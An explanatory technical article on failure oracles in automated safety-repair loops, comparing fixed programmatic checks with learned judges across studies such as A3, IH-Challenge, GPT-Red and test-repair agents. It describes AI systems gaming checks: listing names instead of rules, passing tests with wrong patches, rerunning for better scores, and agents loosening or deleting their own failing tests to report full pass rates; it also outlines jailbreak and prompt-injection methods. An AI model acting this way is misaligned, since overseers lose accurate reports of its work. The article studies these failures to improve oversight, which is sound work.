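# Learned and Programmatic Failure Oracles in Self-Correcting Safety Loops

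## How a self-correcting safety loop works and what its oracle decides

A self-correcting safety loop is an automated procedure that looks for inputs on which an AI model behaves badly, changes the model to behave better on them, and tests the changed model. Developers have traditionally done this by hand, writing examples of the right behaviour when they noticed a problem, training the model on them, and repeating the cycle until the problem seemed to be gone. In a self-correcting loop, software runs the cycle, usually with language models doing several of the steps, and a person may see little more than the starting example and the final numbers.

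A self-correcting safety loop needs a failure oracle, the component that decides whether an output is a failure. A programmatic oracle is a fixed, written check, such as a Python function that compares an answer with a key, a suite of tests for a piece of code, or a rule that forbids certain tool calls. A learned oracle uses a trained model to decide, such as a classifier, a reward model, a probe that reads another model's internal activations, or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

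The term "oracle" comes from software testing. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden and define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. In a later description quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden allowed an oracle to be a table, a set of hand-calculated values, or an informal statement of requirements. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining such a procedure. Barr and colleagues found that researchers had made far more progress on generating test inputs than on checking the outputs, and that a person ends up checking by hand where no specification exists. They also define a "ground truth" oracle that is always right, but concede that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Safety loops have the same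 imbalance, because a language model can easily write many hostile prompts, but a person or an automated judge must then assess every answer.

### One turn of the loop

A3, the Automated Alignment Agent, is a convenient example because its stages are easy to separate. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) applied it to three problems: sycophancy (giving way to a user who is wrong), taking sides on political questions, and "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks for extracting harmful content in one query. They used it mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters.

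The loop starts from a single example of bad behaviour. In a sample configuration from safety-research's *A3*, the project's code repository, a model correctly adds two and two, then apologises and agrees when the user suggests the answer might be five. An agent uses the example to write a hypothesis about what triggers the failure, then writes further hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an existing one. For each hypothesis, a generation tool named Bloom produces 20 harmful queries, and the system writes 20 benign counterparts that look similar but should get an ordinary answer. For sycophancy, the user rejects a correct answer in the harmful queries and rightly points out a mistake in the benign ones. Ten rounds with five or six hypotheses each yield roughly 1,000 to 1,200 queries of each kind.

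The target model answers the queries, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 labels the answers. Claude uses one prompt to judge whether the answer to a harmful query was harmful, and another to judge whether the target model refused a benign query. Zhang and colleagues simplified the judge's task by stating in the prompt whether the query was unsafe and what a proper response would look like. This probably makes the verdicts more accurate, but a mistake in the description of the proper response becomes a mistake in the verdict.

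A3 then repairs the model, using 70% of its generated data for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a held-out set, whose hypotheses differ from those used in training. A second agent fine-tunes the model, reads the validation results, adjusts the learning rate and data mixture, and tries again, for 30 iterations by default. The aim is a failure rate under 5% on harmful queries and a loss of at most one percentage point on general capability tests, with as few needless refusals as possible.

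### How a repair changes the model

A3 repairs the model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on prompts paired with target answers so that those answers become more probable, token by token. A3 trains only a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. A language model writes the target answers from instructions about expected behaviour, so the judge's verdicts do not select them. Other pipelines sample many answers from the model itself, score them, and fine-tune on the best, which Lambert (2025) calls rejection sampling in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In those pipelines, the scorer's mistakes do enter the training set.

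Reinforcement learning trains a model without target answers. The model samples its own answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy, a term for something that produces outputs with certain probabilities. Lambert distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks such as mathematics where a check on the answer can supply the reward. Broadly, the reward comes from a learned oracle in the first method and a programmatic oracle in the second, although language-model judges now serve as verifiers too.

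A widespread way of turning rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt, the oracle gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each answer with its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, give the resulting "advantage" of answer i as follows, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero:

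$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If two of eight answers are acceptable and the oracle judges all eight correctly, the two good answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six bad ones about −0.58. If the oracle wrongly passes one of the bad answers, all three passed answers get about +1.29, so the bad answer is reinforced as strongly as the good ones, and the good ones are reinforced less than before. If the oracle gives all eight the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

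Most such training also includes a penalty for drift. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model as a reference and, in the form set out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), maximises the average of

$$R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π_θ is the policy, π_ref is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes its own answers than the reference did. The policy has to pay, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the intuition, for raising the probability of answers that the reference considered unlikely. An answer that has become ten times as likely adds ln 10, about 2.3, to the penalty before multiplication by β. The penalty depends only on distance.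 It takes no account of whether the drift went towards better answers or towards answers that merely score well, so it can slow the damage from a bad oracle without detecting it.

A loop can also change the rules around the model instead of its weights. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) repairs an agent by revising its instructions, tools, output requirements and validation checks. The example is a financial analyst agent rather than a safety problem, but the cycle is the same. The agent answers five questions, a simulated expert and a language model comment on the recorded runs, and a model turns the comments into tests that form a gate for later versions. A test may combine a literal assertion, such as that the answer contains a certain string, with a rubric that a language model grades, so one gate can include both a programmatic and a learned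 oracle. By default, GPT-5.5 runs the analyst agent, writes the tests and grades the rubrics. OpenAI advises checking that the tests measure the right behaviour before adopting them for the long term.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A yes-or-no oracle can pass a real failure, which is called a missed failure, or flag an acceptable output, which is called a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the oracle flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes.

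These plain terms avoid confusion, because the research literature uses "false positive" in opposite senses. In work on verifiers, a positive is an answer passed as correct, so Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a wrong answer that earns a reward. In work on safety judges, a positive is an output flagged as harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, therefore count an unsafe output that the judge labels safe as a false negative, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, likewise measure recall on unsafe responses.

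| Term | Verifier papers (positive = correct) | Safety-judge papers (positive = unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failure | False positive | False negative |
| False alarm | False negative | False positive |
| Sensitivity to failures | True negative rate | True positive rate, or recall |
| Specificity | True positive rate, or recall | True negative rate |

The term "false positive rate" can also mislead in A3, where it means the rate at which the repaired model is overly defensive on benign queries. This rate describes the model and doesn't measure how often the judge errs. Software testing uses the terms "sound" and "complete" for oracles. As Barr and colleagues define them, a sound oracle accepts only correct behaviour, so it misses no failures, and a complete oracle accepts all correct behaviour, so it raises no false alarms.

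Whether the oracle's errors are random or systematic matters as well as their direction. Systematic errors recur on outputs with a particular property, such as a format or a keyword, while random errors do not depend on any feature of the output that the policy could learn. Gupta and Joshi stress this difference because a policy can learn to produce outputs that trigger a systematic error. Oracle exploitation occurs when the policy changes in a way that improves the oracle's verdict while true quality stays the same or falls.

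### Four jobs for one oracle

Within a loop, the oracle may hold up to four jobs, and the same mistake has different consequences in each.

The judge's verdicts guide A3's search for failures. Before the generating agent writes a new hypothesis, it receives the measured failure rates, refusal rates and sample queries for all earlier ones. If the judge misses the failures that a hypothesis provokes, the agent sees a low failure rate and has a reason to explore elsewhere. False alarms lead it to spend effort on harmless behavior. Missed failures are the worse error here because A3 draws its training, validation and held-out sets from one pool of hypotheses, so a kind of failure that the search never reaches is missing from both the data used for the repair and the data used to test it.

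**Labelling training data.** In reinforcement learning the oracle's verdict is the reward, so a missed failure strengthens bad behaviour and a false alarm weakens acceptable behaviour. If the false alarms fall on answers that discuss a dangerous subject responsibly, the policy learns to avoid the subject. In rejection sampling, a missed failure still puts a bad example into the training set, but a false alarm only throws a good example away. In A3 the judge influences training indirectly, through the agent that reads the validation scores and reweights the data.

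**Deciding when to stop.** The loop compares a measured failure rate with a target. If p is the true rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the measured rate is on average

$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

If an oracle has a sensitivity of 80% and raises no false alarms, a model that truly fails 6.25% of the time has a measured failure rate of exactly 5%, so a loop with A3's target could stop slightly too early. False alarms can make the target unreachable. An oracle that wrongly flags 6% of acceptable answers would give a flawless model a measured failure rate of 6%, and the loop would keep trying to repair the model.

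Stopping at the best score can overstate how well a loop has done, even with a perfect oracle. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger loop in which agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and competed on a leaderboard. The winning score was the best of roughly 150, and they note that taking the maximum of noisy evaluations biases the result upwards. Some agents exploited this by running the same model again in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods, out of 1,601, that a monitor confirmed as cheating.

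**Producing the reported failure rate.** The formula for q applies here too, and its second term matters more as the repair succeeds. Take an oracle with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When the model fails half the time, about one flag in twenty is a false alarm. When the true failure rate has fallen to 2%, the measured rate is 6.7% and nearly three flags in four are false. The published rate can therefore be too high, as in *SARSteer* (2025), where human reviewers of 500 verdicts found 43 false alarms and three missed failures. An oracle that mostly misses failures makes the model look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim.

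A loop can use different oracles for the four jobs. Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise three to five benchmarks per problem, used a benchmark that the agents never saw to choose the method for their wider tests, and kept open-ended conversational audits for the final test. Their benchmark scorers included fixed rules, language-model judges and graders of whole multi-turn transcripts. *ARES*, another red-teaming loop, first repairs its oracle by fine-tuning the reward model to recognise harmful content that it had scored wrongly, and then uses the improved reward model to train the policy. Using two judges that overlook the same failures is no better than using one, so separate oracles help only to the extent that they make different errors.

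### A3's own score and an outside benchmark

On A3's held-out set, the repaired Qwen model gave sycophantic answers to 5.3% of the harmful queries and was overly defensive on 1.1% of the benign ones. The sycophancy rate is just above the 5% target, but the difference means little. If the held-out set contained a tenth of the harmful queries, it had about 100 to 120 of them, so 5.3% is about six bad answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried a lighter remedy, placing 20 chosen examples in the model's prompt, which left a failure rate of 35%.

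Zhang and colleagues then ran a sycophancy benchmark that other researchers had built. The original model failed on 68.0% of it and the repaired model on 42.0%. This improvement is well outside the reported margins of about 2.5 percentage points, but 42.0% is still about eight times 5.3%. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell only slightly, from 52.9% to 52.4%.

The test questions changed along with the scoring, so the gap alone does not show that the judge is at fault. A rough calculation also suggests that the judge is not the only cause. If the true failure rate on A3's held-out set were also 42% and the judge raised no false alarms, it would have to miss about seven of every eight sycophantic answers to produce a rate of 5.3%. That seems like too many for a judge whose prompt describes the expected response.

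Much of the difference plausibly comes from the questions. A3's sycophancy data consist mainly of conversations in which a user rejects a correct factual answer, and the same agent generated every query, starting from one seed example. Keeping some hypotheses out of training does not guarantee that they are harder. When Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler repair method against nesting jailbreaks, the model failed on 19% of the validation queries and only 12.7% of the held-out ones. To measure how much each cause contributes to the gap, someone would need audit labels, which are verdicts from a source more trusted than the oracle, on a sample of the answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had already judged.

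## Programmatic failure definitions and what they miss

A programmatic oracle is a program that its author writes and freezes before the loop starts. It computes each verdict from the output and some stored task data, without consulting a trained model. The same output in the same environment always gets the same verdict. If A3's judge were a short program of this kind instead of a language model, anyone puzzled by its scores could read the code to see which answers it passes.

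Such an oracle can still be wrong in two ways. It may have a bug, so that the code does something its author did not intend, or a specification gap, where the code works as intended but does not test what the author wanted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately builds a specification gap. A language model receives six digits, each a 1 or a 2, with a table that assigns a pair of digits to each, and it must replace every digit with its pair. A correct answer has all six pairs right, but the reward check reads only the last pair. Of the 4,096 ways to write six such pairs, 1,024 end in the right pair and one is correct. Under GRPO, the 1,023 wrong answers that end in the right pair would earn the same advantage as the correct answer.

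A repeatable oracle also repeats its wrong verdicts. As Chuyifei Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it on every attempt, whereas random errors tend to average out over training. A programmatic oracle's errors are therefore systematic almost by definition. The exceptions come from the environment. For example, a browser test that passed earlier can fail on the same code if a slow server makes it time out.

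A grader written by a language model still counts as programmatic if its developers froze the code before training, because no model takes part in the verdict. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses a learned oracle, because the model that writes the tests is still being trained. Each test is an ordinary program, but the standard a repair must meet changes with the model's weights. The median test contained no assertions before training and 11 afterwards, and the model's tests rejected 87.4% of incorrect repairs after reinforcement learning, compared with 73.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

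A rule list that goes out of date is still programmatic, but its specification gap grows even though the code stays the same. For example, a grader that uses a list of names to check whether a chatbot mentions competitors will miss any competitor founded after the list was written. A hybrid grader, such as the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that runs tests and then a learned judge of style or safety, is only as repeatable as its learned part. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that even in mathematics, a verifier can be a model that compares two expressions.

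### IH-Challenge: choosing tasks that Python can grade

IH-Challenge is an OpenAI reinforcement learning dataset in which Python code supplies the safety reward. It trains a model to respect the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, with the system message first, followed by the developer, the user, and tool output. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's earlier hierarchy training, from 2024, relied on language-model judges. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) warns that such judges are fallible, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) add in *IH-Challenge* that they are prone to reward hacking, the more common name for oracle exploitation.

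Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy with sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions of the i-th most trusted role allow. Going down the ranking,

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An instruction applies only if the model can follow it together with every higher-priority instruction. If the system message says to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for the PIN, no response can satisfy both, so the user's request does not apply.

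A complete oracle for this definition would have to interpret any possible instruction. Guo and colleagues chose instructions that code can check, such as including the word "kiwi", producing valid JSON, or never revealing a PIN. Each task has a trusted message with such an instruction, a Python grader, and an empty slot for a less trusted message. An attacking model writes only in the slot. The grader tests only compliance with the trusted message, so the attacker can't change what counts as a failure, and the developers can finish the grader before any attack exists.

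They also kept the tasks easy. Otherwise the attacker could win by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words, and the reward would measure counting ability. They left out jailbreaks because Python code cannot grade them objectively.

A language model wrote the tasks and graders, along with a few answers each grader should pass and a few it should fail. Guo and colleagues parsed the code, removed harmless formatting differences, ran each grader on its sample answers, and kept only those that reliably separated the two groups. This removed almost all mismatches between task and grader but could not guarantee that a grader was right, so they finished with a manual review. The sample answers are a weak test because the model that wrote them also wrote the grader and could misread the task in the same way both times.

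During training, the attacker drafts a message, tests it on the current model, and revises it based on the programmatic grader's result until its budget runs out. The finished attack then becomes part of a training prompt, and the same grader determines the reward for the model's answers.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against 127 human red-teamers, who could refine their messages as they went and earned bounties for success, rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The red-teamers worked on IH-Challenge tasks, but many of the other benchmarks cover different kinds of conflict and use language-model graders, so the improvement extends well beyond what the Python code measures.

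The losses appeared in qualities that no grader measured. On questions typical of ChatGPT use, the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, and OpenAI lists them under the heading "No capability regressions". Scores on science and mathematics tests held steady. The losses occurred even though the training data included some ordinary tasks to protect such abilities. The comparison does not show whether narrow grading or something else in the training caused them.

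Guo and colleagues anticipated one specification gap. A model that refuses every request never reveals a PIN, so they added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they trained without these tasks, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the over-refusal score, where higher is better, fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety evaluations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A loop that selected models by robustness alone would have chosen the model trained without these tasks, despite its lower scores on the other two measures.

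### GPT-Red: a different reward for each kind of failure

GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI trained alongside a population of defending models and then used in training GPT-5.6. It covers some of the failures that IH-Challenge left out, and its rewards depend on what code can check. For direct prompt injections, where an attacker's message conflicts with a more trusted one, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) expands the IH-Challenge design and keeps programmatic checks, such as whether the defender revealed a PIN or put text into the required structure.

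Indirect injections reach an agent through material it reads, such as an email or a web page. Here the attacker earns a reward for achieving an assigned goal, while the defender must ignore the planted instruction and complete its original task. Without the second requirement, a defender that stopped working would look perfectly safe.

For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues used rubrics that measure how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender to lower it. Two filters stop the attacker from getting high scores too easily. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would tell the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation. Both filters repair a specification gap in the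 rubric, which measures harm in the answer but does not account for where the harmful content came from.

A mixture of programmatic and language-model checks also determines whether an attack is valid. An attack may have to stay within a length limit or match the format of the tool response it replaces. Invalid attacks earn no reward, so a failure counts only if a valid attack succeeds against the defender. Wallace and colleagues reviewed these checks qualitatively and judged them highly effective.

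The attackers found gaps in the programmatic rewards too. In one example, the system message forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms, the user asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted Chinese characters as a violation. Few people would call that a safety failure, but the attacker was rewarded for it, and training a defender on that verdict would discourage it from using Chinese. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous edge cases.

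OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but GPT-Red also helped train that model. Attacks written by people are a more independent test. On a set of these, Wallace and colleagues recorded one successful attack against GPT-5.6, and inspection showed that it was a grading error.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The Chinese reply was a false alarm. A policy has more incentive to exploit missed failures, because they earn it reward for work it has not done. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual check applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels.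 A model can pass this check without finding a rule by listing the eastbound trains by name.

Helff and colleagues wrote a stricter check that renames every train and car, leaves colours and other attributes alone, and tests the same answer again. A real rule still passes, but an answer that relies on a list of the old names fails. GPT-5-mini produced no lists of this kind at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 458 of 498 such shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks. Some answers contained the list within something that looked like a rule.

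GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models without this type of reinforcement learning produced no shortcuts, but they differ from GPT-5 in many ways, so a training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models the same way except for the check. With the usual check, a gap between the ordinary score and the score after renaming opened midway through training and kept widening. With the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero. Both checks were fixed programs, so a better specification was enough to prevent the gap without a learned judge, at least in the one family of logic puzzles tested.

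Ordinary software rarely allows such a neat correction. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports with tests that decide whether a patch (a proposed code change) has fixed the bug. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to write patches that pass these tests without solving the problem, then ran each patch alongside the reference fix to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests.

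The comparison with the reference fix was necessary. Rajan's first version, from June 2026, reported 28.6%, but in three of its 14 vulnerable tasks the supposed cheat was the correct fix. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be acceptable. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

These weaknesses have affected real training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, was fine-tuned on recorded attempts whose patches passed their tests. Rajan examined 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One passed its tests despite creating a security hole by removing the HTTPS and signature-method checks from a service that issues login tokens.

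Test suites can also reject correct solutions. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes an audit in which a model writes wrong patches and correct patches that differ from the reference, then runs them. The audit found 30.0% of suites too permissive and 17.6% too strict. Adding tests can catch more wrong solutions but also reject more correct ones. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra generated tests cut the share of wrong solutions that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but acceptance of correct solutions fell from 100% to 80.52%. New tests can also have bugs. In Rajan's repair experiment, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block bad patches also failed on the reference fix. Fuzzing a grader with deliberately wrong outputs before training can expose some gaps.

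A gap in a test does not always harm the model trained against it. Chuyifei Zhang trained code models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a set of programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a replacement set of about a hundred per task. After 400 training steps, the main pair of models differed by 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks, although the original tests had inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points. The models already made the same mistakes before training, and these did not become more common during training.

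The contrast with the train puzzles probably depends on how many tasks a trick works on. Listing names works on every puzzle, so each success makes the next one more likely. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually doesn't help with another. Scale may also matter, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) found, according to Rajan's summary, that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalises to broader misalignment. Chuyifei Zhang notes that the mistakes in the weak-test experiment read as honest attempts, without the cheating behind that result. A specification gap that rewards ordinary incompetence may therefore be less dangerous than one that rewards a deliberate workaround.

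### When the loop can edit its own tests

In all these cases the check at least stayed the same while the model changed. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a loop in which the check could change too. Five language-model agents explored a large business web application, wrote browser tests for it, ran them, and rewrote the ones that failed. The agents were repairing the same tests that served as their oracle, and their main signal of success was whether those tests passed.

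Lee collected 300 consecutive reports covering ten groups of test scenarios. In seven groups, all the remaining tests passed after an average of 3.4 rounds of repair. In one of the seven, an agent had changed a test to require that a value be "truthy" (in programming, almost anything other than zero or an empty value) instead of equal to 5. In another, an agent deleted a test that had kept failing, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. Counting these two groups as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%.

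These tests were never a programmatic oracle by the definition above, because nobody had frozen them. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to a test's assertions and any reduction in the number of tests. Software can detect both by comparing file versions, so a simple fixed check could protect the tests.

### Fixed checks beside a learned monitor

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests fixed checks and a learned monitor on the same agent runs. The agents, mostly small open-weight models, used tools to gather facts and, in the runs for this comparison, reported a total. The learned monitor is a small recurrent network trained only on healthy runs. At each step, it predicts the next step's measurements, including features of the text and the model's uncertainty and tool use. It raises an alarm when its accumulated prediction error passes a threshold.

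One fixed check recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. A third compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. Dubey also wrote a five-line test for runs that end without an answer. None of these checks needs training or a threshold.

| Failure | Fixed checks | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All failures in the first comparison | 96% caught; 0 of 63 healthy runs flagged | 54% caught; 11 of 63 healthy runs flagged |
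| Invented figures, deliberately provoked | 26 of 26 caught | Too few healthy runs to score |
| Run ends silently without an answer | 7 of 7 caught | Missed |
| Looping | 44% caught by the format check | 48–100%, depending on the dataset |
| Abrupt change of goal | 0% caught by the format check | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Cascading tool errors | 0% caught by the format check | 17–100%, depending on the dataset |

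The first row overstates how well the checks work, because Dubey wrote them after inspecting failures from those runs. A fairer test used 120 new runs and left the code unchanged. The checks caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. With only 64 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%. Recomputing totals alone caught 54% of the failures, and adding the check for required calls raised that to 93%. The required-calls check works only if someone knows in advance which calls a task requires.

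Dubey then used the verdicts for repair, returning each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and letting the agent continue from there. Among 55 runs with wrong results, retrying alone fixed 16%. Telling the agent which check had failed, without the values, fixed 45%. Adding the values that the check had found fixed 36%, so the agent did not seem to need the answer. Only the 45% result remained significant after correction for the number of methods tested. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them.

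The monitor's alarms led to fewer recoveries. In 25 live runs with deliberate faults, a retry fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had changed its goal and none of the other 20. When a tool was broken, the retry fetched the same broken result. Helff and colleagues' models learned to satisfy their checks without doing the work, but these agents had no chance to learn this because neither form of repair changed their weights.

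A wrong but plausible number from a tool can defeat both methods, because it looks normal to the monitor and the total still adds up. Otherwise the trade-off is fairly clear, since a fixed check covers fewer failures but judges them consistently. Dubey's monitor reacted to changes of goal and chains of errors without being given descriptions of them. But when Dubey moved it to another model family without recalibrating it, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The checks, applied unchanged to the same family, caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in ten healthy runs. No such check is available for jailbreaks, so a loop that repairs them needs a learned oracle.

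## Why classifiers and model judges err more inside a loop

A learned oracle gets its standard of failure from labelled examples, a prompt, or both. Developers know its accuracy only for the kinds of output they have tested it on, but a loop keeps producing other kinds.

### Forms of learned oracle

A safety classifier is a model trained on outputs that people have labelled harmful or harmless. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, comes with a well-known one, a fine-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Given a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, it predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour.

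A reward model, trained on people's preferences, detects harm only to the extent that those preferences reflected it.

A probe is a small classifier that learns whatever pattern in a model's activations separates two groups of examples. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) fitted probes to activations recorded while models read true and false claims.

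A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given instructions for judging a response, and a rubric judge splits that judgment into parts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares several of both kinds. The judge from JailbreakBench gives one overall verdict. StrongREJECT checks whether the response is a refusal and, if it isn't, rates how convincing and specific it is. JADES breaks the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. The judges also define failure differently. JailbreakRadar can count incomplete or fictionalised help as a successful jailbreak, while StrongREJECT would give a vague answer a low score.

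A judge's prompt only partly determines what it treats as a failure. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with safety policies that departed from the usual ones. Under one policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. On 779 prompts in four languages, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Leaving out the standard policy made almost no difference to accuracy.

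When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often, so they had not simply misunderstood the instructions. A developer who writes a custom policy into the judge's prompt may therefore get a loop that mostly enforces the policy of the company that trained the judge.

### The argument from changing outputs

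The case for expecting more errors inside a loop has three premises:

1. Developers measure an oracle's accuracy on one collection of outputs.
2. The loop's search and repair change the outputs that the oracle has to judge.
3. The oracle's accuracy differs from one kind of output to another.

If all three hold, the measured accuracy need not hold inside the loop. It could in principle rise, since the loop might move towards outputs that are easier to judge. The reason for expecting a fall becomes clearer if sensitivity is written as an average over kinds of failure:

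$$s = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here w_k is the share of real failures that are of kind k, and s_k is the share of those the oracle flags. Suppose an oracle catches 95% of blunt failures and 60% of failures written as stories. If nine in ten failures are blunt, its sensitivity is 91.5%. If a repair removes most of the blunt ones, so that eight in ten of the remaining failures are stories, its sensitivity falls to 67%, although the oracle has not changed. Repairs tend to shift the weights toward the kinds of failure the oracle catches less often, because they remove the failures it detects.

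Developers test classifiers and model judges on fixed collections of examples. Eiras and colleagues report that HarmBench's developers first validated their classifier on 600 human-labelled samples. Good judges do well on such collections. Mu found that, on 400 labelled responses to jailbreak attempts, JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,458 individual criteria, such as whether a coding agent had kept its system prompt secret. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the records of coding agents. These best judges were about as accurate as trained human annotators, who scored 94.5% on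 the reports and 90.5% on the records when compared with the final labels.

### How search and repair change the outputs

Search is designed to change the model's outputs. The GCG attack appends strings of odd-looking tokens to a request, and Best-of-N randomly changes the request's characters and tries again, up to 10,000 times. The responses to such prompts can look quite different from those in an ordinary validation set.

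For repair by reinforcement learning, the change has an exact form. Take any two answers y and z to the same prompt, with rewards R_y and R_z. Under the objective described earlier, reward minus β times the KL penalty, the best possible policy π* makes their relative probability

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(z)} = e^{(R_y - R_z)/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}$$

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes policy optimization against a reward model as an exponential tilting of the reference policy. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores 0.5 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises about 150-fold. Answers that were rare in the reward model's human-labelled training data can therefore become common, including any that the reward model scores too highly.

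A reward model fitted to the first policy's answers may no longer be the best available fit once the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this typically happens after the first training step, and that even unlimited labels on the first policy's answers would not fix it. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent people's judgements exactly, so it has to trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others. It makes the trade-off that best fits the answers it was trained on, but the updated policy produces different ones.

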